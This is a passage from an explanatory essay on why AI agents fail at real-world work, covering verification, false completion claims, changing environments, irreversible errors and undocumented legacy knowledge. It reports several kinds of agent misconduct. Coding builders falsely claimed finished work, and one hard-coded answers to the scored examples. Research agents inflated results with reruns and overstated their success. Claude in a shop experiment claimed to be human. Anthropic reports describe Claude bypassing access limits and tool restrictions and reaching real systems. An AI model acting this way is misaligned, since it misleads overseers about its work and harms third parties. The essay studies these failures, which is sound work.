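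Deciding what to prove was unusually easy in this project, because almost any library should run without crashing and the fuzz tests already expressed that requirement in code. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, another requirement that people had written down beforehand. But a proof that a calendar library never crashes doesn't show that it returns the right day of the week for a given date.

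Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying the right property and choosing the right assumptions. Their company sells verification work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. However, Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can have bugs.

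The protection is even weaker if the agent also chooses which property to prove. On the customer-records job, an agent might prove that the new file has exactly one row for every row of the export. That proof would be valid even if the agent had used the wrong export.

### Claiming to be finished

Suppose the agent writes the conversion script, never runs it, and reports that the records are in the new format. This is a premature completion claim: a report that a task is finished when it is not, or when the agent has not checked. The claim is premature even if the script works.

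If the agent had run the script and compared every row with the export, but missed a fault that the comparison couldn't reveal, its report would be an honest mistake. If it had stopped and told the manager that it could not identify the right export, it would have given up, but she would know that she had no file. Its report would be deliberate deception only if the agent knew that the records were not ready and said otherwise to mislead her. A log can show that an agent never ran its script, but it seldom shows why the agent claimed success, so researchers can count premature claims more reliably than deceptions.

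Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause and attributed 8 of 31 failures by GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1 to premature abandonment. Because the samples included only failures, they don't show how often the models abandoned tasks overall. They also don't show how often the models falsely claimed to have finished, since an agent can abandon a task without making that claim. Both models are now far out of date.

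### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) provides newer counts. In this benchmark, a coding agent called the builder must deliver another agent that meets a customer's written requirements. In ten of the 25 tasks the builder starts from nothing, in ten it adds features to an existing product, and in five it tries to raise an existing agent's score on some benchmark. In the first 20 tasks, the builder sees two example cases and can submit its work for scoring on them a limited number of times. The researchers then freeze the work and run it on six hidden cases, which also test written requirements that the examples leave out.

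The main comparison used five models in OpenAI's Codex harness: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and Qwen3.6. None was the strongest model available that month. The highest average score on the hidden cases was 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for new features.

Eleven of the 50 runs that built a new agent ended with at least 90 points on the examples, but what they delivered averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of these runs, Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that analyses databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that recognised phrases from the two example requests and ran queries prepared for them, without ever calling a language model. The script scored 96 on the examples and failed all six hidden cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

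Many of the programs had code that looked complete but did not do the work. Of 270 hidden-case runs of newly built agents, 157 (58%) produced no valid result, nearly always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. Qwen3.6 accounted for most of the crashes within the first second, so its failures inflate the 58%.

Other failures were silent. In 28 of the 33 runs where builders delivered new features, at least one feature was missing, never used or only partly working. One product that writes documentation ran without errors and reported the job complete, but left four of its five kinds of output empty on every hidden case.

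Wang and colleagues also compared the builders' final reports with the records of their runs. They counted a claim as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so a failure on the hidden cases was not enough.

| | New agents | Raising a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Claims that the records contradicted | 6 | 3 |
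| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admissions that the records contradicted | 0 | 0 |

Of the 40 reports that claimed completion, 9 (23%) made contradicted claims, compared with 15% of all reports. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. In four of the nine cases, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. One round after the grader had given both examples 5 points out of 100, Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and validated.

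Most of the claims that the records did not contradict were probably wrong too, because the products did poorly on the hidden cases. Only three of the 50 new agents scored above 50 on those cases, so at least 20 of the 23 claims of completion were about a product that earned half the marks or less. Many of these builders had tested their work, but only on the two examples. Under the definition above, some made an honest mistake after checking and others had hardly checked at all, but the published counts do not separate the two groups.

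The delivered agents also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered new features, the delivered agent's own logs or files contradicted what it reported on at least one hidden case. One agent reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

Feedback didn't always help, even when it located the error. In eight of ten runs with new features, DeepSeek V4 Pro received feedback naming a requirement that its work violated, but delivered a version that still violated it. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better when improving a web-research agent that had scored zero on all 50 examples. Flash traced the zeros to a missing authorization header, restored it and revised the research instructions, and the agent's score on the hidden cases rose from 18 to 46. The fault in that run was a single technical one that Flash could test directly.

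### Research results that nobody can score cheaply

In research, an agent may have a number to improve but no good check on whether it has discovered anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The baseline was a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human-written paper that neither agent had seen.

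GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting method. But both agents implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They described their new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on.

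Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will typically beat the method's true average by about three points, even if the method does nothing. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

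Both agents recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. This is stronger evidence of deception than anything in the AgentSWE reports, but Owen and Bye are unsure whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, a person using the results has to check everything.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the number altogether. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original authors then reviewed. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

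The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method could, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

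Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents were fairly honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. The agents replaced attractive claims with negative findings when the evidence went against them. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, acted as a kind of verifier by reviewing it for the conference. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

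A missing verifier cannot be the whole explanation, because the reviews found many of the same faults as the human experts and gave the agents good reason to continue. The agents lacked a better idea, or the willingness to start again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had most of the same problems, though that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. The team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. That limit may also partly explain the model's poor result in Epoch AI's test.

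### Self-written tests, second opinions and evidence

An obvious remedy is to have agents write their own tests. Wang and colleagues tried this on two AgentSWE tasks, translating scientific documents and turning documents into slides, with three runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in each condition. When they instructed the builder to invent varied test cases and run its work on them, the average translation score rose from 39.2 to 48.9. The runs varied so much that the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The slides average hardly moved, from 29.6 to 31.2, though the runs varied less.

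Examples from the customer helped far more. Providing two example cases instead of none raised the average by 34 points on one of the same two tasks and 29 on the other, though adding two more brought no further gain. A builder that misunderstands the requirements will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding, which someone else's example can expose.

A second model can act as a judge, but its usefulness depends on what it can examine. One judge that read the source code of the newly built agents without running them could not tell which ones would fail. Excluding Qwen3.6, it gave almost the same average score to agents that later earned nothing on the hidden cases (44.2) as to those that earned something (45.8). In the research projects, by contrast, the main agent was instructed to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five cases in the logs where a helper invented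 or misrepresented a result.

The reviewing model in those projects is harder to assess. It was too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the model recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. If it can tell good research from bad, companies could use it to train better research agents by reinforcement learning. The agents also used outside reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

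A third approach is to require evidence for each claim. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten new-agent tasks with a rule that the delivered agent must record what it does, and gave that agent two and a half times as long for each case. The builders still averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, and a third of the hidden-case runs produced no valid result. The time limit, model and grader all differed from those in the main comparison, so these scores cannot show whether the rule helped.

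Evidence may improve the accuracy of reports more than the quality of the work. When the builders made the nine false claims, the records that contradicted those claims already existed. Comparing files would have exposed at least two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered a program that matched no version it had run, and GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file that was identical to the one it had started with. A harness could reject a claim of completion until the exact files delivered have passed a run, though nobody in these studies measured the effect of such a rule.

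It would not help with the wrong customer export. The agent could attach an accurate log of a successful run and an accurate row-by-row comparison with the file it had used, but the manager would still have to notice that it was the wrong file.

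## Changing environments and irreversible mistakes

If the manager notices the wrong file before the nightly job reads it, the agent can delete it and convert the other export. After that, customers may have received wrong invoices, which a second conversion won't recall. Most of the experiments so far gave the agent a fresh start on every run and surroundings that changed little unless it acted, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that can become irreversible.

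### Four properties

Four properties of a task matter here, and a task can have any one of them without the others. Some disappear in a frozen test copy, a copy of a system that testers cut off from the outside world and restore before every run.

| Property | Example from the customer-records job | In a frozen test copy |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes without the agent acting | While the script runs, a salesperson adds twelve customers, so the new file is already out of date | Gone |
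| The requirements change | Halfway through, the manager decides that the file is for marketing and wants the closed accounts removed | Usually gone, because the testers write the instructions once |
| The state cannot be reset | The billing system emails wrong invoices to customers | Gone, because the testers restore the copy and no customer gets an email |
| An effect cannot be traced to its cause | Invoicing fails the morning after the agent replaced the file, but the company also updated its billing software that night | May remain |

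Asking questions can clear up an unclear instruction, but it can't reveal a later change of requirements. A manager who forgets to mention the closed accounts already knows what she wants and can say so if the agent asks on Monday, but she can't tell it about a change of mind she won't have until Wednesday.

Resetting a system returns it to an earlier state, while recovering means reaching a good result after a mistake. A company can't unsend an incorrect invoice, but it can recover by sending a corrected one with an apology.

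A frozen copy of a system can still contain hidden causes, because it may have the same automatic rules as the original. But testers can run the copy with and without the agent's change and compare the results, while an agent working on the live system usually gets only one run.

METR's list of sixteen complications covers all of these properties except changing requirements. But most of METR's tasks are too stable and forgiving to test them well, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

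### The value of being able to undo a mistake

Suppose a job has 20 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each one. If any error ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

If the agent can undo nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance rises to

$$(1-0.02\times 0.1)^{20}=0.998^{20}\approx 0.96$$

Suppose two agents each have an independent 2% chance of making an error at every step of a job, and any error they can't undo makes the job fail. If one can undo nine in ten of its errors and the other can undo none, they would finish a 100-step job 82% and 13% of the time, respectively. The second agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well as the first.

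These figures are based on the assumptions that every step carries the same risk, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent notices every error it could undo and repairs it without using extra time or resources. An agent that notices only half of its reversible errors repairs 45% of all its errors, and its chance of finishing the 20 steps drops from 96% to 80%. The share of errors that an agent can undo also shrinks with time. It can replace the wrong customer file in a minute at noon, but it can't take back the invoices that have gone out by the next morning.

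### Working days with surprises

*ClawMark* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 office tasks, each lasting two to six simulated days. Between days, the test software changes the agent's environment by, for example, adding emails, moving meetings or rewriting spreadsheet rows. The agent is told about some of these changes in a morning message, but discovers the others only if it looks. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage, and one morning its files include a new sensor log from the warehouse and a different table of rates, both added without notice.

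The researchers tested seven models from early 2026. On the 73 tasks that lasted exactly three days, six of the seven scored lower on the second day, when the first outside change occurred. Claude Opus 4.6 fell the most, from 80.6 to 69.0 points out of 100. The exception, Qwen 3.6 Plus, started at only 56.7 and gained about a point. On the third day, the other six still scored lower than on the first.

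The second day may also be harder because mistakes from the first day carry over and the work is different. The individual checks give more specific evidence. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks for whether they had caught an unannounced change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. However, they failed almost as often (53.6%) on checks for whether they had recorded their results in the right system, a step that does not require noticing a change.

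Serious violations were less common. *ClawMark* checks for actions an assistant must never take, such as approving the insurance claim before the fire department's final report arrives. Agents failed 7% of these checks, and they made a forbidden irreversible change in only 3 of 91 checks. In one project-management task, however, all seven models broke at least one such rule.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), a newer benchmark, simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent works a single simulated nine-hour day, handling routine duties alongside a project that involves several departments and includes steps only its colleagues can do. New tasks and events can arrive during the day, and the handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent solves a workday only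 if it completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Because there were only 56 workdays, Claude Fable 5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 80%.

The all-or-nothing rule makes differences between models look large. Suppose a day has ten duties and an agent's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. An agent that gets 96.5% of its duties right would have a perfect day 70% of the time, while one that gets 85% right would have one only 20% of the time. *ClawMark* reports both kinds of score and shows a similar gap between them: Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 75% of the available marks but got everything right in only 20% of the tasks. For an employer, the stricter score better indicates whether an agent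 can work unsupervised, while the partial score better indicates how much of the work it can take over.

ORGWorld doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from change, because its workdays also involve many duties, company rules and waiting for colleagues. The workload alone could explain part of the difficulty. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that agents completed 16.7% of their tasks when they had 12 at once and 8.7% when they had 46. To isolate the effect of change, researchers could rerun each ORGWorld day and tell the agent about every duty and event at the start.

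### Users who change their minds

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), a small pilot study from October 2026, looked at changing requirements using 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model played three types of user. The "nitpicker" keeps the same goal and asks for precise corrections, the "vague requester" leaves most decisions to the agent, and the "mind changer" reverses course partway through. For comparison, the agent also attempted each task with the full description and no further conversation. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that is now old.

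| User | Tasks solved (of 11) | Tasks in which the agent broke working code (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Full description, no conversation | 3 | 2 |
| Nitpicker | 4 | 5 |
| Mind changer | 4 | 4 |
| Vague requester | 3 | 5 |

The mind changer did not reduce the number of tasks solved, but the agent broke working code in two more tasks than without a conversation. It had solved one of these tasks cleanly from the full description. With the mind changer, it still fixed the original bug but caused 17 previously passing tests to fail.

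Brehme and colleagues conclude that vague or changing requirements lead to more broken code, but eleven tasks are too few to establish this. The agent also broke working code more often with the nitpicker, whose goal never changed, than with the mind changer. These results suggest another explanation, which is that each extra round of editing gives an agent another chance to break something, whatever the reason for the edit.

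The study also tests only a mild kind of change. The researchers scored every run with the original tests, so the program had to end up behaving the same way whatever the user said during the run. In the example they describe in full, the mind changer asks for one fix for a bug in an astronomy library and then demands a different approach, and the agent succeeds after five rounds. By contrast, a manager who decides that the customer file is for marketing instead of billing wants a different result, and some of the finished work becomes wrong.

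### Effects without a visible cause

An agent may also cause damage that it cannot see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a practice version of ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical faults. The practice version has more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 workflows, which are chains of actions that start when certain data change.

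In one example, the agent has to assign two devices to an employee without giving anyone a device that requires a higher security clearance than they have. The employee has three devices and a clearance of 4, and both new devices require a clearance of 4. The agent assigns one, and the system confirms it. But a hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three devices, so the employee's clearance drops to 3. Another workflow then removes every device that requires a clearance of 4, including the one the agent assigned. The agent receives only the confirmation, so it assigns the other device too and breaks the rule.

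Gupta and colleagues ran four models on 50 longer tasks of this sort under two conditions. In one, the agents saw only the system's replies to their own actions, and they finished 2% to 8% of the tasks without breaking a rule. In the other, they also saw a log of every change in the database, including those the workflows had made, and they finished 14% to 30%. Because the tasks were the same, this is good evidence that hidden effects cause failures.

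The log didn't solve the problem, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with it, reaching the goal in 58% of the tasks, but it broke a rule in about half of those. A log shows a side effect only after it has happened, and the agent still has to work out which rule caused it and what will happen next. The models are about a year old, and the researchers chose tasks that involve hidden workflows, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would cause such damage in an ordinary company. The researchers also cleaned up the test environment between runs, which confirms that a resettable copy can keep this property.

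### A shop run by Claude

Few experiments combine all these difficulties for long. In one that does, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Stock and demand change regardless of what the agent does, customers ask for new things, and a completed sale is hard to reverse. If sales fall, the cause might be a new price, a dull product or a quiet week at the office.

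In the first phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point Claude claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had better tools and expanded to New York and London. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the shop became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors.

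Measuring performance by profit may hide some errors here, because later gains can partly offset them. A shop that sells one cube too cheaply can make up the loss on the next hundred drinks, but later profits don't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

The improvement also has no single clear cause, because the models, tools and locations all changed between the phases. Nobody can rerun the same months with the old model and the same customers. A benchmark would allow that comparison, but it would have to simulate the customers, who caused much of the trouble.

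### Live websites and frozen copies

Researchers can test agents' browser work on the live internet or on copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 websites that its developers host, so every agent finds the same pages and nobody is charged for an order placed by mistake. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44% of the benchmark's 108 tasks.

Comparing this result with a score from live websites wouldn't isolate the effect of freezing them, because the tasks would differ too. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same task on a live site and on a copy made that day. Even then, a lower score on the live site could mean that the layout changed during the test, the site blocked automated visitors, or the grader was out of date. If a task asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and the stored answer dates from March, an agent that finds today's cheapest flight will be marked wrong. A live score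 can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, while a score on a copy doesn't test how the agent handles pages that change or block it.

The live web also involves people who never agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
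- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool

Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Still, when an agent submits a form to a public agency, an official may have to read it and check whether it is genuine. Restarting the test doesn't remove the form or give back the time the official spent on it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

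A benchmark score leaves out these harms to others unless the benchmark's designers add checks for them. In the recovery calculation, an error that the agent undoes counts as harmless. On a real website, the agent might correct its mistake and finish the errand after the mistake has already harmed someone else.

### Staging copies, backups and approvals

Companies faced these problems long before they had AI agents, and they have ways to make mistakes reversible. They test changes on a staging copy (a working duplicate of the live system), keep backups, and require a person to approve risky steps. In terms of the earlier calculation, these measures catch errors before they do harm or raise the share that someone can undo. They would help a lot with the customer-records job, because the agent could convert the records in a staging copy, run the nightly job there and check whether the invoices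 came out right.

But a staging copy contains only what somebody put into it. If the copy leaves out the nightly job, the test will pass and the live system will still fail. A copy also leaves out customers and suppliers, who may react in unexpected ways. And it is safe only if it is isolated from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which a supposedly offline environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude gained access to real companies' systems.

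Backups work best when people discover the damage quickly. Suppose an agent damages the order database at ten in the morning and someone notices at four. Restoring last night's backup repairs the damage but also erases every order that customers placed during the day. If nobody notices for six weeks and the company keeps its backups for 30 days, every remaining copy contains the error. A backup also can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a confidential price list to a stranger.

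Requiring approval can stop an irreversible step, but it depends on the approver's attention. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that asking for an "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, because people get tired of checking. At the 2% error rate in the recovery calculation, 49 of every 50 approval requests would be fine, which may explain why a busy person soon starts approving them out of habit.

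An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible steps would interrupt people less, but someone has to know which steps are irreversible. Sending 4,000 invoices clearly is. Replacing the customer file looks easy to undo, and a manager who doesn't know about the nightly job would probably approve it.

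## Legacy systems and tacit knowledge

The manager doesn't know about the nightly job because the person who set it up left two years ago without telling her. A company depends on a lot of knowledge like this, which people have or once had but which isn't in any of the documents an agent receives. The problem is worst in legacy systems, old systems still in use that are often poorly documented and risky to change.

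### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Some knowledge is written down, but in places where nobody thinks to look. Suppose one line in a configuration file on another server starts the nightly job and names the customer file. An agent could find that line in seconds by searching the server for the file's name, but it has no particular reason to search there, and the company may not have given it access. The search would fail if the job's program instead built the file name from parts, such as the word "customers" and the date.

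Other knowledge is unwritten, though somebody could easily write it down. A billing clerk might know that the older of two exports is better because a colleague corrected several hundred addresses in it by hand. But the agent doesn't know she exists, and the manager may not think of her. The agent could compare the exports and see that the addresses differ, but not which ones are right.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, is knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. A clerk might glance at some invoices and feel that something is off before she can say what. Asking her for her rules won't help an AI agent much, because she doesn't work from rules. The agent would have to show her the invoices and let her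 react, or study many that she had accepted and rejected.

Programmers often use "tacit" for anything undocumented, but the difference between tacit and merely unwritten knowledge matters to a company that wants to hand work to agents, because interviews can recover what is merely unwritten but will miss much of what is tacit. A single job may need recorded, unwritten and tacit knowledge. Kwa and colleagues describe a maintainer fixing a bug, who guesses at the cause from past bugs, finds it through fluency with the code, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. The past bugs are probably on record, and a colleague could state the priorities, but much of the fluency is likely to be tacit.

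### Why old systems have so much of it

Many of the best-known legacy systems use COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* cited IBM's figure that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. OpenAI says such software is hard to maintain because the documentation may be incomplete, the original developers may have left, and important business rules may survive only in the code.

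When a rule exists only in code, an agent can learn what the rule does but may not learn why it exists. Suppose an old billing program skips every customer whose number begins with 9. An agent that reads the program can copy the rule exactly, but the numbers might belong to test accounts deleted in 2004, or to customers whom the company agreed not to bill after a lawsuit. Dropping the rule would be harmless in the first case and expensive in the second.

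Outdated documentation can be worse than none. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) describes how code and its specifications diverge over the years, leaving large programs that are hard to understand. If a specification from 1998 includes a discount that the company abolished in 2006, an agent that trusts the document will restore it.

Other programs also come to depend on an old system's output, as the nightly job does. Searching the customer database's code won't reveal the job, because the reference is in the job's code. After thirty years, a system may have dozens of dependants that no single person could list. If it also has no tests, a new version can only be checked against what the old one does, including its mistakes, which some dependants may rely on.

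People who run a legacy system build up tacit knowledge of it. An operator who has watched the overnight run for twenty years may sense from its pace that it is going to fail, and restart it. If a company replaces the system, nobody will think to record her role in keeping it running.

A separate problem is that models are trained on less COBOL than Python or JavaScript. More training can reduce this gap in general knowledge. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), experienced COBOL developers ranked a model trained specially on the language above GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two general models that are now very old, on every translation from Java to COBOL. But a model wouldn't learn from more COBOL training why this company skips customers whose numbers begin with 9.

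### Maintainers, contractors and models

In a small experiment that is now mainly of historical interest, Kwa and colleagues measured how much it helps to know a project. They took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one that contained two separate jobs. METR's maintainers had already fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Outside contractors and agents using three models from 2024 then tried most of them. Maintainers scored the results as they would review a pull request. A change scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed small corrections before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite minor complaints, and 1 if they could merge it as it was.

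| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0, slightly different version) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

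The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The description of issue 8, for example, was little more than a note that hierarchical bootstrapping, a statistical procedure, currently doesn't reweight runs, so an outsider had a lot to work out. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent nearly two hours and the result still needed corrections.

The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. o1 scored an average of 43% on the four issues that both groups timed. Using o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and the average slope, the time-horizon formula predicts an average success rate of 33% from the contractors' times and 80% from the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon therefore corresponds better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of someone who knows it well.

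But the match holds only on average. o1 nearly always solved two of the four issues and never solved the other two. No agent solved Issue 11, which involved adding comments to ten files, although it was the easiest of all for the maintainers. The best result was partial credit for one run by GPT-4o. Even judging the issue's difficulty by the contractor's time of 93 minutes, o1 should have solved it in about a third of its attempts.

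Contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Looking up DVC in public documentation is far easier than finding out what one company's ten files are for.

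The ratio of 5 to 18 times may not hold for longer jobs. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers on the four issues, which looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes than a multiple of the maintainers' time. If so, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a newcomer about nine hours and twenty minutes, only 1.2 times as long. Four small issues are too little evidence to be sure, and a newcomer to a bigger or older system would have far more to learn.

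Knowing the project also made reviewing quicker and more consistent. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a submission, compared with 8 for contractors, and agreed much more closely on scores. But if reviewing an agent's attempt takes 3.5 minutes and doing the job takes 5, the maintainer gains little by delegating it, even when the agent succeeds.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

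A developer working with an AI tool can supply the knowledge it lacks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers work faster with AI than without it. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real issues, nearly all of which were then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

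The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Issues actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI, a figure METR has since rounded to 20%. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been very small, but the developers' later estimate was clearly wrong.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including undocumented knowledge of the project. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place for its edits. Another knew what data would pass through the code, so he knew that one line had to stay to handle an odd case of backwards compatibility. The researchers call this knowledge tacit, but the second developer could describe the odd case, so by Polanyi's definition it was only unwritten. He added that such things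 are very hard to give the model as context. This may be because there are so many of them and he would remember each one only when he saw the relevant code.

The other four explanations were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the size and complexity of the code, and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, of which developers accepted fewer than 44%. The slowdown was larger on issues where developers rated their own experience highly. AI could help a lot on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used a certain feature of Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, thought AI had saved him three hours.

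That pattern doesn't prove that missing knowledge limited the AI. A developer who already knows what to change can do it quickly, so even a well-informed assistant would save little time. The trial can't separate these two effects, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on any one of their explanations. Missing knowledge was probably only part of the problem. METR reviewed 15 changes an agent wrote for two of the same projects, and none was mergeable, even though those projects document their work well and discuss it in public.

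METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment had begun to lose the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

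A reanalysis supports METR's concern about the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly predict where AI helps and withhold those tasks from the experiment, it will underestimate the average speedup.

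The follow-up shows that the 19% slowdown is a poor description of current AI tools, but it provides little evidence about the role of project knowledge. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped the new developers more, since some of their projects were smaller and younger. The estimates instead suggest that AI helped the returning developers more. That difference may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap heavily, or to the practice with AI tools that the returning developers got in the earlier study.

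METR later avoided the selection problem by giving all participants AI and the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the task had no company history behind it, so the experiment can't show how much a newer model helps when nobody has written down the important facts.

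### Moving old code to new languages

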